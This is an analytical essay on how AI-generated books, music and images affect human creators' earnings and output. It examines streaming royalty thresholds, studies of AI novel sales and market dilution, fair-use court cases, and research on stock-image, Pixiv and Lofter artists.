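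Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 plays in the previous twelve months. The threshold works well against people who upload AI tracks in bulk to get a few plays on each. At 0.4 cents a play, 100,000 tracks with 50 plays each would earn $20,000 a year without the threshold and nothing with it. A beginner with one song that gets 900 plays a year would lose $3.60.

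The threshold does less to stop organised fraud. The accounts in the Smith indictment produced about 241 million plays a year, enough to take 200,000 songs past 1,000 plays each. Spotify therefore also charges labels and distributors for tracks with blatant fake plays. In September 2025 it said it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in twelve months, and it announced a filter to identify spam uploads and stop recommending them. It doesn't penalise music just because it was made with AI.

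Deezer has no such cut-off, but since 2023 it has given extra weight to artists with at least 1,000 plays a month from at least 500 different listeners, which is harder for a few fake accounts to achieve. It also excludes fraudulent plays from the royalty calculation. Without that exclusion, fully AI-generated tracks could receive up to 3 percent of the pool. If Deezer catches all the fake plays, and fake plays are still as common as in 2025, those tracks would receive less than half a percent.

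Most fake plays on Deezer seem to go to music that isn't fully AI-generated. Even if fully AI-generated tracks get 3 percent of plays, the top of Deezer's range, and 85 percent of those are fake, that is about 2.6 percent of all plays. Across the whole catalogue, 8 percent of plays were fraudulent, so other music accounts for about two thirds of the fake plays.

Kindle+ is open to the same kind of fraud, with fake accounts turning pages instead of playing songs. Breed notes that Amazon pays for at most 3,000 pages per title per customer. At 0.47 cents a page, that is still $14, more than a month's subscription, and an account can open many titles. Filling 3,000 pages used to take effort, but a chatbot can now do it in an afternoon. Amazon bans authors from rewarding people for reading their books and monitors for manipulation, but unlike Deezer, it doesn't publish how much of the reading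 it finds to be fake.

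## Whether human authors earn less per book

Kindle Unlimited's rate per page has hardly moved since 2022, and human authors as a group probably receive more from its fund than they did then. But a novelist deciding whether to write another book wants to know what that book will earn. This can fall even in a growing market, if the number of books grows faster than spending:

average revenue per book = total revenue / number of books

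If readers spend 50 percent more on books and the number of books doubles, average revenue per book falls by a quarter. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who have the best data on dilution, use the term for both this decline and a decline in the market share of books with no AI text.

Average revenue per book and the human share of revenue can both fall without any human author earning less. Suppose 100 human-written novels earn $1,000 each. Then 50 AI-generated novels enter the market and earn $490 each, all from readers who would otherwise have bought nothing. Average revenue drops from $1,000 to $830 and the human share drops from 100 to about 80 percent, but every human author still earns $1,000. The better test of harm compares what human-written books earn with what similar books earned before AI-generated books arrived.

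### The sales data

Chakrabarty and colleagues randomly sampled 15,000 self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, roughly in proportion to each genre's share of new releases. They dropped 581 that had no usable sales data, which left 14,419, about 60 percent of them some kind of romance. They asked authors for copies, borrowed others from libraries and bought the rest so they could run the full text of each novel through the AI detector. One of the "Big Five", the largest trade publishers, gave them daily sales, prices and ranks up to the end of June 2026.

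The researchers calculated each day's revenue as copies sold times price. That is the amount customers pay, and an author on Amazon's higher royalty rate gets at most 70 percent of it. The data also don't separate purchases from Kindle Unlimited borrows. If a borrow counts as a sale at full price, the revenue figures overstate authors' earnings from heavily borrowed books, because authors usually earn less from a borrow than from a sale.

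The publisher has an interest in the result, since big publishers want AI companies to pay for training on their books. But the researchers chose the novels without knowing which contained AI text, so it would have been hard for anyone to bias the sample.

### What AI novels earn

Novels with substantial AI text, meaning more than 25 percent, made up 20 percent of titles but only 11.3 percent of revenue in their first 90 days on sale, including any pre-orders. Novels with no AI text made up 62.9 percent of titles and 72.5 percent of revenue. Dividing each group's share of revenue by its share of titles gives their relative revenue per title:

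(11.3 / 20.0) / (72.5 / 62.9) = 0.49

An AI novel earned about half as much as a human-written one, mostly because it sold fewer copies. It sold 53 percent as many, at prices about 8 percent lower.

The 25 percent cutoff hides a large difference within the AI group. Chakrabarty and colleagues also give the totals for other cutoffs, and subtracting one from another splits the novels more finely:

| AI share of text | Share of titles | Share of revenue | Revenue per title (no AI text = 100) |
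|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 72.5% | 100 |
| Up to 10% | 12.2% | 12.3% | 87 |
| 10 to 25% | 4.9% | 3.9% | 69 |
| 25 to 50% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 73 |
| Over 50% | 15.0% | 7.1% | 41 |

Novels that are mostly AI text sell much worse than those that are a quarter to a half AI text. This doesn't show that adding AI text to a given novel would lower its sales, because authors who let a chatbot write most of a book probably differ from those who use it for a few scenes. *'They're likely to get squeezed'* (Rogelberg, 2026), a Fortune article about the study, reports that nearly 1,000 of the novels, or about 7 percent, were more than 90 percent AI text.

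AI novels' share of the sample's sales was close to zero in early 2023. By the second quarter of 2026, novels with substantial AI text had about 20 percent of sales, and those with light AI text had another 19 percent. AI's share of all novel sales must be lower, because the sample contains no books from before 2023, and old thrillers still sell and hardly any of them contain AI text.

AI novels have also reached the top ranks. Chakrabarty and colleagues listed the 25 sampled novels with the best Amazon sales ranks in each genre each week. By the second quarter of 2026, novels with at least some AI text made up about 40 percent of these lists, and novels with substantial AI text made up 31 percent of new entrants.

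These bestseller lists rank only the novels in the sample and aren't Amazon's own. Getting onto them was much easier at the start. In the first quarter of 2023, the sample had fewer than 400 novels, of which perhaps a dozen were science fiction, so nearly every science fiction novel would have made the top 25. By the end, about 450 science fiction novels were competing for those places. The added competition should have made it harder for weak AI novels to get in, so their growing share of the lists is probably real. They are still scarce at the very top, however. Among the best-selling 5 percent of novels at launch, 10 percent had substantial AI text and 73 percent had none.

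### The most prolific and best-paid AI authors

Chakrabarty and colleagues studied whether AI makes authors publish more by following 824 author names for up to a year after their first novel with substantial AI text. Only 385 published another such novel, and 287 of those increased their monthly output. The busiest quarter of the 385 produced 60.5 percent of the group's later AI novels. A few names published dozens of books a year, almost all of them with substantial AI text.

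The figure of 287 out of 385 overstates the effect. It leaves out everyone who tried AI once and stopped, and it includes authors with no earlier book in the data. Those authors' output before AI is counted as zero, so a single further novel counts as an increase. Among all 824 names, 311 (38 percent) published more than before.

Customers spent $1.7 million in a year on the highest earner's eight AI novels, an average of over $200,000 per novel. The top novel grossed $643,000 on 80,431 copies, or about $8 a copy. Its author would receive around $450,000 if every copy were sold at the 70 percent royalty rate. Each of the 15 top-earning AI novels grossed at least $220,000.

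These authors made their money from a few hits, whereas the 200 romances Coral Hart produced with a chatbot sold about 250 copies each. A novel counts as having substantial AI text even if a human wrote nearly three quarters of it, so it is also unclear how much of the hits AI wrote. Many authors use several pen names, so the most prolific may be publishing and earning more than these figures suggest.

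### Why the headline figures exaggerate the fall

The study's most quoted result compares the first quarter of 2023 with the first quarter of 2026. The number of novels that sold at least one copy in the quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling novel fell by 54 percent (8.9 / 19.2 = 0.46). Part of this fall would have happened even if nobody had written novels with AI, but Rogelberg treats the result as evidence that AI books cost human authors money.

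The sample contains only books released since January 2023. In the first quarter, every novel in it was new. Three years later most were old, and novels usually sell best soon after release. Suppose that 100 novels come out on the first day of every quarter, and that each earns $100 in its first quarter and 30 percent less in every quarter after that:

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 13 |
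|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels on sale | 100 | 200 | 300 | 1,300 |
| Revenue | $10,000 | $17,000 | $21,900 | $33,000 |
| Revenue per novel | $100 | $85 | $73 | $25 |

In this example, which involves no AI, the number of novels grows 13-fold and revenue grows 3.3-fold, so revenue per novel falls by three quarters. Yet a new novel earns as much as one did at the start.

The effect of ageing in the real sample must be smaller than this. Releases sped up over the period, which kept the mix of books younger, and many old novels stopped selling and dropped out of the count. Most of the first quarter's novels were also on sale for only part of that quarter, which held down their revenue. The published figures can't be used to calculate how much of the 54 percent would remain without ageing.

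The study's largest multiple has the same problem. The cumulative number of novels released grew 38.3-fold over the 13 quarters, but a steady flow of releases would have produced 13-fold growth by itself. The average quarter therefore had about 2.9 times as many releases as the first (38.3 / 13), which is still a big increase but much smaller than the 38.3-fold figure suggests.

Much of the 8.9-fold rise in revenue is spending that moved from books published before 2023, which aren't in the sample, to newer ones that are. The growth figures therefore can't show whether AI novels brought new money into the market.

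Copies sold grew 7.3-fold, less than revenue, so the average price per copy rose by about 22 percent. This is slight evidence against a price war, although the rise may only reflect introductory discounts on the first quarter's novels.

### Comparing novels at the same age

Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared what novels released in 2023 and 2025 each earned from pre-orders and their first 90 days on sale. This avoids the ageing problem, because a 2023 novel gets no credit for having been on sale longer. It also avoids comparing a 2025 novel with launch sales from an earlier quarter when fewer books were on sale.

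Revenue per selling novel fell in six of the eight genres. It rose 4 percent in science fiction and 21 percent in the group that combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror. Among novels with no AI text, it fell in every genre except that combined group, where it rose 35 percent.

The average for human-written novels is the most important result in the study, because it excludes weak AI books. Chakrabarty and colleagues compare the market to a college class. If weaker students enrol, the class average falls but the stronger students' grades stay the same. Human-written novels correspond to the stronger students, and their average fell too.

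AI also arrived latest and spread least in the fantasy and horror group. If a general slump in self-published fiction had caused the losses, fantasy and horror should have suffered too. Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that revenue per book fell most where AI text had spread furthest.

Revenue per novel rose in 2024, both for novels with AI text and for those without, and fell below its 2023 level only in 2025. AI's share of new books was already rising in 2024, so this timing counts against the idea that AI books steadily reduce everyone's income. It fits the explanation that revenue is being spread over more books, because Reimers and Waldfogel found that new ebook releases on Amazon barely grew in 2024 and then rose by two thirds in 2025.

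### What else could explain the fall

Chakrabarty and colleagues rightly call their comparisons "associational", since they know what human-written novels earned in 2025 but not what those novels would have earned without AI competition.

The argument relies heavily on fantasy and horror, which is only one group of genres. Even if AI had no effect on which group did well, there would be a one in eight chance that the only group to grow was also the least exposed to AI. A fashion for fantasy novels would produce the same pattern in the data.

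Hits can also distort average book revenue. If a year's sample includes 100 human-written novels in a genre, one that takes in $100,000 at launch adds $1,000 to the average. Medians would show more clearly what happened to an ordinary novelist. The averages also leave out novels that sold nothing at launch, so if more human authors sold no copies, the real fall would be larger than the measured one.

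The group of authors writing without AI may also have changed. Reimers and Waldfogel found that among established authors, the less successful ones used AI more. If those authors leave the group, its average should rise, which makes the measured fall more striking. But stronger authors had begun to use AI by 2025, and their departure would lower the average.

The study also found that human-written novels held about 88 percent of top-25 places in the genres and months with the fewest AI books and about 63 percent in those with the most. This difference is weaker evidence of lower earnings per book than it seems. Some of it is expected, because AI novels will normally hold more of a genre's top places when they make up more of the genre, even if human authors sell as many copies as ever. AI also spread over time, so the months with the most AI books are mostly recent ones, when other things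 had changed as well.

Human-written novels' lead over AI novels was narrower in genres with more titles in the Kindle Unlimited subscription, by 8.5 percentage points in share of sales and 8.4 points in share of revenue. The comparison has only a few genres on each side, because there are eight in total and the middle ones are left out. Chakrabarty and colleagues don't claim that the subscription caused the difference.

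Reimers and Waldfogel's data suggest otherwise. In their much broader sample, the number of ratings per human-written book held roughly steady while the number of AI books rose rapidly. Both results could be right, because their sample includes traditionally published books and many kinds of non-fiction, which could hide losses among self-published novelists. A book can also earn less while collecting as many ratings as before, and ratings projected over six years are a less precise measure than 90 days of sales.

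Self-published novelists in most genres probably earned less from a new book in 2025 than in 2023, and AI competition is a plausible reason for some of the fall. The evidence isn't good enough to estimate AI's contribution, or to extend the finding to authors with traditional publishers.

### What authors report earning

Surveys of authors cover all their income rather than income from one kind of book, but the most detailed recent one is too early to show whether AI has reduced earnings. The Authors Guild, the largest US writers' organisation, surveyed about 5,700 authors on their 2022 earnings, nearly all of which they earned before ChatGPT was released. The median full-time author made $10,000 from books, or $20,000 including other writing-related work.

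The survey is useful mainly as a baseline. Publishers Weekly's *Author Incomes Post Small Gains* (2023) also reports that full-time authors in Kindle Unlimited had the same median book income as full-time traditionally published ones. Romance authors had the highest median, more than three times that of mystery and thriller writers and nine times that of literary novelists. Romance, which makes up most of Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, was therefore the genre where authors had the most income to lose.

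In the newest survey, Written Word Media's *2026 Mid-Year Author Survey*, 582 self-published authors described what was working and what was getting harder. It measures sentiment, so it is a poor guide to changes in income. Written Word Media sells book marketing, and the authors it reaches may be more businesslike than most.

Even a random sample of 582 would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. A bigger problem is that the people who answer may not be typical authors. Locus' *Author Income Survey* (2019) made this point about an earlier Guild survey, whose 5,067 respondents came from the Guild, nearly 20 other organisations and some self-publishing platforms. Without a list of all authors, nobody can calculate what share of them responded or check whether the respondents were typical. A quarter of the respondents had earned nothing from books or writing,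 so the median depended heavily on how many such people took part. The survey put median writing income at $6,080, down 42 percent from 2009, long before chatbots could have caused a decline.

Authors who have given up writing are unlikely to answer surveys of authors' income. If the lowest earners quit, the median income of those who remain can rise even though nobody earns more.

An author's total income can rise while income per book falls. An author with five books that each earn $2,000 a year makes $10,000. If each book's earnings fall to $1,700 and the author publishes a sixth that also earns $1,700, the total is $10,200. A survey of authors' incomes would record a 2 percent increase, though the author is doing more work and each book earns 15 percent less.

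### Market dilution as a legal theory

Whether AI books reduce human authors' sales has become important in US copyright law. Fair use lets people copy protected work without permission in some circumstances. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) lists the four factors courts weigh: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the work's market or value.

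A copy normally harms the market for the original by replacing it. Someone with a pirated PDF of a novel has less reason to buy the novel. Market dilution is a broader kind of harm. An AI company copies thousands of novels to train a model, people use the model to write new novels, and the new novels compete with the originals without reproducing them. The US Copyright Office endorsed this theory in a pre-publication report on AI training in 2025.

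In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered whether AI hurts authors' sales in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), in which authors had sued Meta for training its models on their books. He thought that AI could flood the market with "endless" images, songs, articles and books (Insurance Journal, 2025). In his view, training that led to such a flood would be illegal "in most cases", according to the AI lawsuit blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). Meta won because the authors had barely argued this point and had no meaningful evidence of lost sales.

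Days earlier, Judge William Alsup had rejected the same theory in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* explains that he compared AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also produces more competing books. Alsup found that the training was fair use but that Anthropic's use of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to one of the largest settlements in US copyright history, according to *Training on Trial* (2026).

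Both judges also rejected the simpler claim that training harms authors because they lose the licence fees AI companies would otherwise pay. Fenwick notes that Chhabria called this circular. Any unlicensed use deprives the owner of a fee, so if that counted as harm, fair use would never apply. Dilution therefore matters more to authors, since it is one of the few ways left to show harm when a model doesn't reproduce their books.

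The main objection to the dilution argument is that copyright doesn't protect anyone from competition. A novelist who reads a hundred thrillers and writes a better one owes their writers nothing. Chakrabarty and colleagues, including the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, accept that competition without copying isn't infringement. They answer that the AI company did copy when it trained the model, and that the large number of competing books results from that copying.

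This answer works only if the competition depends on the copying. If a company could train an equally good model on licensed and out-of-copyright books, human novelists would face the same competition but have no legal complaint. The comparison with schoolchildren also has a weakness, because a pupil takes years to learn to write a novel and then writes them one at a time, whereas a model can supply thousands of people at once. Chhabria and Alsup disagree about whether that difference in scale should matter.

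### The 2026 cases

The first federal appeals court ruling on AI training, in September 2026, went against the AI company. ROSS Intelligence had used notes from the legal research service Westlaw to train a rival search engine. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court held that this wasn't fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the material for a very similar purpose. Some law firms had switched from Westlaw to ROSS.

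That is ordinary substitution, so the case doesn't establish that dilution counts. ROSS's system also returned passages from existing court opinions and wrote nothing new. The court "went out of its way" to say that the case wasn't about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

A more direct test is pending in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling about a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and the New York Times. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked him in September 2026 to decide on fair use without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders in November. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers' claims cover 10.8 million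 works.

The US government has sided with OpenAI. According to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026), the government calls dilution a "deeply flawed" theory because the alleged harm comes from works that don't infringe anything. The United States (2026) also argues that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licence fees. That may be a good reason not to require licences, but it has no bearing on whether AI books take sales from human ones.

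Authors' groups are divided over the dilution theory. In a brief for the ROSS appeal, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and allies including screenwriters called dilution a "recognized and compelling" harm. The Authors Alliance filed a brief against the theory in the OpenAI case. It worries that courts would apply the rule to other kinds of copying that authors rely on, because "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it" (quoted in Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

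### Whether the sales evidence would satisfy a court

Chhabria asked what effect AI competition "actually" has on sales of the books it competes with, and whether this effect will grow as models improve. Chakrabarty and colleagues offer their study as evidence on both questions. The study is far better evidence than the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had, but a plaintiff relying on it would still have two gaps to fill.

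Fair use concerns the works that the AI company copied. The human-written novels in the sample came out between 2023 and 2026, so many are probably too recent to have helped train the models that competed with them. A novelist suing over a 2015 thriller would need to show that AI books had reduced sales of that thriller, and the sample has no books that old.

The other is the link between the copying and the competition. Chakrabarty and colleagues have some evidence about language. They measured how much of each top-earning novel consisted of rare expressions, meaning strings of five or more words that appear in no more than five books in Google's index and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. One example is "The question circled his mind like a vulture".

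| | Text made up of rare expressions |
|---|---|
| Top 50 novels with substantial AI text | 45.0% |
| Top 50 novels with no AI text | 37.7% |
| 200 award-winning or nominated literary books | 19.1% |

Among the 200 top-earning AI novels, novels that earned ten times as much had about 7.6 percentage points more of this language. Human-written bestsellers showed no clear pattern, though the difference between the two trends could be due to chance (p = 0.063).

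The AI novels share more unusual phrasing with existing books, but human-written genre bestsellers are closer to the AI novels in this respect than to the prizewinners. Much of the overlap therefore seems to come from the way people write popular genre fiction. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't trace a passage to a particular book or show that anyone copied it, and some of the matching books may contain AI text.

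## Whether human creators produce less or leave

If novels and photographs earn less than they used to, some people will stop making them. Economists call this crowding out when it is caused by competition, in this case from AI work. Cheap AI work can also cause market expansion, a rise in total sales from purchases that nobody would otherwise have made. Both effects occurred together on one large stock-image site.

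### A stock-image site lets in AI

Since December 2022, the site that Goldberg and Lam studied has let artists sell AI images if they label them. It still bans AI images of real brands because of copyright concerns. An artist can therefore sell an AI picture of a tennis ball but not of a Starbucks café.

This exception gave Goldberg and Lam a comparison group. They treated each of 1,841 narrow search terms, such as "road rage", as a separate market, and compared changes in the ordinary markets with changes in the 395 branded ones. They could use the site's labels to tell AI images from human-made ones because the site screens uploads and suspends artists who lie.

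Goldberg (2026) presented the newest results in May under the title *Generative AI & Creative Goods*. The number of new images rose 136 percent and total sales rose 82 percent, while sales of human-made images fell 28 percent. Artists uploaded 15 percent fewer human-made images, and the number of active artists working without AI fell 29 percent. If each figure was 100 before AI, the results look roughly like this:

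| | Before AI | Human, after | AI, after | Total, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images | 100 | 85 | 151 | 236 |
| Sales | 100 | 72 | 110 | 182 |
| Active artists | 100 | 71 | 76 | 147 |

Of every 110 AI images sold, about 28 replaced a human-made image and 82 added to total sales on the site. Some of those added sales may have come from rival sites, in which case the stock-image market grew by less. Buyers also pay for a monthly quota of images, so some may have just used more of their quota.

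The table is only a rough guide, because Goldberg estimated each figure separately. Dividing sales by images suggests that a human-made image became about 15 percent less likely to sell, but Goldberg's direct estimate is 5 percent.

The 29 percent fall probably includes artists who switched to AI and newcomers who now start with AI instead of a camera, so it isn't the share of artists who gave up. The remaining human artists sold about as many images each as before (72/71 = 1.01) but uploaded about 20 percent more each. They may have worked harder for the same sales, or the least active artists may have left.

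There is some evidence that weaker artists left. Goldberg and Lam trained a model on images from before the change to predict from an image's appearance whether it would sell. By this measure, the quality of human-made images rose 2 percent. "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave," Goldberg says in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025). But a high score means only that an image resembles what used to sell, and a 2 percent rise is small next to a 29 percent fall in the number of artists.

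The comparison with branded markets may exaggerate the drop in human uploads. If a photographer gives up photographing tennis balls and photographs Starbucks cafés instead, human uploads fall in the ordinary markets and rise in the branded ones, so comparing the two counts the move twice.

Some of the estimates also changed a lot between versions of the study:

| | 2025 version | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
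| New images | +78% | +136% |
| Total sales | +39% | +82% |
| Active artists | +88% | +47% |
| New human-made images | about −13% | −15% |
| Active human artists | −23% | −29% |

The estimate of growth in images rose by about three quarters, the estimate for sales more than doubled, and the estimate for artists nearly halved. The estimated declines for human creators changed much less, so they are safer to rely on than any exact figure for how much the market expanded.

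### Small markets and pictures of people

In the 2025 version, AI changed small markets the most. In niche markets, production shifted almost completely to AI, and sales also grew by the largest percentage. Production costs could explain this. A photographer may have to travel, hire a model and get permission to shoot, which is rarely worthwhile for a subject that few buyers want. Writing a prompt costs about the same for a rare subject as for a common one.

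Goldberg reports in the 2026 results that human artists are moving into niches. This and the 2025 finding can both be true, because they use "niche" differently. The 2025 version used it to mean a search term with few images, while the 2026 results use it to mean an unusual kind of image, which the researchers identify by converting each picture into a long list of numbers that describes its appearance. AI images cluster together on this measure, and human artists have responded by making pictures that look less like them. AI could therefore supply most of the pictures for an obscure search term while the few human-made ones became more distinctive.

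The number of artists working without AI and their output both fell in markets for pictures of people, but fell much further in markets for pictures of objects, animals or places. Goldberg and Lam suggest that a legal rule contributed to this difference. Anyone who sells a picture of a recognisable person needs a signed release from that person, which is harder to provide for an AI-generated face.

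Another possibility is that human artists were protected because the image generators of 2023 were bad at drawing people, making errors such as six-fingered hands. That advantage has mostly gone, but any protection from the release rule probably remains.

### Fewer uploads from illustrators on Pixiv

Artists can also lose out to AI on sites that are free to view. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studies Pixiv, the world's largest site for anime and manga art. Artists use this free site to attract paying subscribers and commissions. Much of the work is fan art of existing franchises such as Pokémon.

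Kim and colleagues looked at what happened after NovelAI launched its image generator in October 2022, shortly before the leak that affected prices on the commission site Mihuashi. By November, AI work made up 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4 percent of new comics. The generator could draw a good single picture, but it couldn't keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next. They therefore used comic artists as the comparison group for illustrators.

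Nearly all the AI work came from newcomers. Fewer than 0.5 percent of the 670,000 established illustrators switched to posting mainly AI pictures. The newcomers who used AI each posted about 15 pictures a month, ten times as many as established illustrators did.

Over the six months after the launch, established illustrators' uploads fell 10.1 percent relative to those of comic artists. This probably understates the effect, because Kim and colleagues stopped counting each artist after their last post. Someone who quit in November 2022 drops out of the data after that month instead of being counted as uploading nothing. The estimate therefore mostly reflects reduced posting by artists who were still active.

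Artists who upload less to Pixiv may not be drawing less, either. On Mihuashi, artists completed more than three times as many orders for character drawings after the same generator appeared. Most of them probably weren't the artists on Pixiv, but an illustrator with more paid work would have less time for free posts.

Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that uploads by commercial illustrators, who link to places where people can buy their work, held up about 6 percent better than uploads by other illustrators. Relative to comic artists of the same kind, however, commercial illustrators' uploads fell 14.3 percent, compared with 9.4 percent for other illustrators. This drop is larger because commercial comic artists' uploads rose about 12 percent relative to those of other comic artists. Commercial illustrators look worse hit only on the assumption that their uploads would otherwise have followed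 the same trend as commercial comic artists' uploads.

The most prolific 1 percent of illustrators, who had posted at least 12 times a month, cut their uploads by about 15 percent. The middle groups cut theirs by 7 to 10 percent, and the less active half posted about 7 percent more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helped less experienced artists with sketches and details.

This pattern may explain why earlier studies, which looked at atypical creators, found larger declines, of 21 to 38 percent. Peukert and colleagues studied photographers whose work a site's editors had selected, and Lin studied digital artists whose work a site had featured.

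### Lost bookmarks and crowded franchises

Pixiv users can bookmark a picture to save it to their collection. After the launch, human-made illustrations gained 28.5 to 32.4 percent fewer bookmarks a month relative to comics, a serious loss for artists who rely on attention to find subscribers. The two groups had already begun to diverge in the two months before the launch, possibly because of an unusually large comics fair that August, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

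AI pictures were popular enough to explain much of the loss. In their first three months online, they averaged 63 bookmarks a month, compared with 75 for human-made illustrations. At that level of popularity, a large number of AI pictures can draw a lot of attention away from other work.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether artists lost more where there was more AI work. For each franchise, they calculated

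AI index = monthly AI illustrations after the launch / monthly illustrations before it

The index was highest for the video game *Genshin Impact*, at about 0.6, and close to zero for some older manga series. An increase of 0.5 in the index was associated with about 45 percent fewer bookmarks per picture and 7 percent fewer uploads per artist. The link with bookmarks is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for the link with uploads is weaker (p = 0.075).

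Some artists changed what they drew, or at least how they labelled it. Pixiv artists describe their pictures with tags such as "black hair". Among the 15 percent of illustrators whose usual tags attracted the most AI work, the share of tags heavily used for AI pictures fell from about 20 to 18 percent. An artist can remove a tag without changing the picture, so the drop may partly be an attempt to avoid appearing next to AI work in searches.

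The illustrators whose franchises attracted the most AI work also diversified, covering about 0.06 more franchises a month than other illustrators, or one extra franchise for every 17 artists. Both changes are small, and part of them might have happened anyway, because someone who has drawn almost nothing but *Genshin Impact* for a year is more likely than most to try something else.

### Artists who object to a platform

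Artists may also stop posting because they disapprove of what a platform is doing. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (Fu, Ghose and Huang, 2026) compares two Chinese art sites that took opposite positions on AI in early 2023. Graffiti Kingdom banned AI art on 22 February, and Lofter launched an AI profile-picture generator on 6 March.

Lofter's artists were furious about its AI art generator. The company said the same day that it had trained the tool on open-source data, not on their work. It also offered 10,000 yuan for each picture the tool turned out to have copied, according to RADII's *Creatives in China Are Pissed About Lofter's A.I. Art Generator*. It took the tool offline two days after the launch and later apologised twice.

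Fu and colleagues compared artists who had been on each site for the same length of time, such as those who had been on Lofter for a year when the tool launched and those who had reached that point before the launch. Activity on Lofter fell by more than 15 percent and stayed lower for at least six months, according to the Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026).

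The number of pictures may have fallen much further. The main estimates use the logarithm of one plus the number of works, which handles months with no uploads but doesn't translate into a percentage change in works. On this scale, an artist going from one picture to none counts as a 50 percent drop, not 100 percent. The study's *Online Appendix A Platform AI Policies* (2026) also models the number of works directly, and its estimates convert to a fall of 23 percent in the first month and about 45 percent in each of the next two.

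On Graffiti Kingdom, activity rose slightly after the ban, even though the site had lost its AI uploads. It is unclear how long the increase lasted. The Marketing Science Institute says two months, but in the appendix one set of estimates stays positive for six months and others fade by the third month.

Fu and colleagues compared artists with earlier ones, so their estimate of the tool's effect would include the effect of anything else that discouraged posting on Lofter that spring. The rise on Graffiti Kingdom makes a general slump in online art less likely. But artists who also used other sites cut back more on Lofter, so some of the missing pictures may have been posted elsewhere. The most popular artists also cut back more.

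### Competition or protest

It matters which of these motives is stronger. A platform can win back artists who left in protest if it changes its policy, but those who left because AI pictures were outselling theirs won't return unless the new policy also reduces the number of AI pictures.

Competition from Lofter's own tool can't explain much of the fall there. The tool was online for two days, and from the second day users could only use its output for profile pictures. Only 7 percent of the thousands of complaints that Fu and colleagues analysed were about the tool itself. Most were about AI more generally, and the three main worries were that AI would replace artists, that its work was bad and that it infringed copyright. The worry about replacement is a fear of future competition, so the two motives overlap even here.

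The results from the stock-image site are harder to explain as protest. A photographer who wanted to punish the site for welcoming AI would have stopped uploading pictures of brands as well as pictures of tennis balls, so comparing the two kinds of market would largely cancel out the effect of a protest. A boycott of Pixiv would also cancel out if comic artists joined it as readily as illustrators. Artists' anger can't explain why viewers bookmarked fewer of their pictures.

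Objections to AI training are harder to separate from competition. Peukert and colleagues found that photographers uploaded less after learning that their pictures were being used to train AI, so some artists react to training itself. On Pixiv, AI work spread furthest in some franchises partly because they had plenty of fan art to train on. Artists in those franchises faced the most competition and also had the most reason to object to training, so part of the fall in their uploads could be protest.

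### Why established authors publish more

Authors who were already publishing before ChatGPT seem to have gone the other way. Reimers and Waldfogel collected every book in eight narrow Amazon subcategories from 2008 to 2025, about 480,000 in all, and followed authors who had first published between 2010 and 2022. How much a group of authors publishes depends partly on how long ago they started, so they separated this from the effect of the date:

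ln(n_tv) = ω_t + μ_a + ε_tv

Here n_tv is the number of books released in month t by authors who first published in month v. The term μ_a accounts for the time since their first book, a = t − v, and ω_t is how productive authors were in month t after that adjustment. This measure of productivity was steady from 2020 to mid-2023 and rose above that level from 2024.

Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI has not displaced established authors. Their evidence makes a large displacement unlikely, but it has no comparison group like Pixiv's comic artists. If established authors published 10 percent more but would have published 20 percent more without AI competition, ω_t would still rise.

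The simplest explanation for the increase is that the authors used AI themselves. About 10 percent of the books they published after 2022 contained AI text. If together they used to publish 100 books a month, they could now publish 111 while still writing only 100 without AI. AI can also speed up planning and editing without leaving any text for a detector to find. In an April 2025 survey that Reimers and Waldfogel cite, 45 percent of 1,229 authors said they used AI in their work.

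Novels also take a long time to write. Many books that came out in 2023 were under way before ChatGPT existed, so discouraged authors could have kept releasing books for a year or more. This delay might explain why output didn't fall at first, but not why it was rising two and three years later.

Loyal readers may give authors some protection. A fan waiting for the next book in a series won't accept a stranger's novel instead, whereas someone who needs a picture of a petrol station doesn't care who took it. But popular artists on Lofter cut their output the most, even though they have loyal followers too.

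A better explanation may be that AI books are weaker competitors than AI pictures. Going by the rough figures above, an AI image on the stock-image site was about 86 percent as likely to sell as a human-made one. Novels with substantial AI text sell only slightly more than half as many copies as those with none. Comics on Pixiv were partly protected because AI couldn't keep a character consistent over several panels, and a novel needs consistency over hundreds of pages.

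Output is also an imperfect measure of how authors are doing, because an author who earns less from each new book but needs a certain income may write more. An illustrator who posts for attention has less reason to increase output.

The choice of subcategories may also affect the result. Two of the eight are fantasy and romantasy. Fantasy belongs to the only group of genres in which Chakrabarty and colleagues found rising revenue for human-written novels. A boom in fantasy could raise established authors' output even if authors in other genres were giving up.

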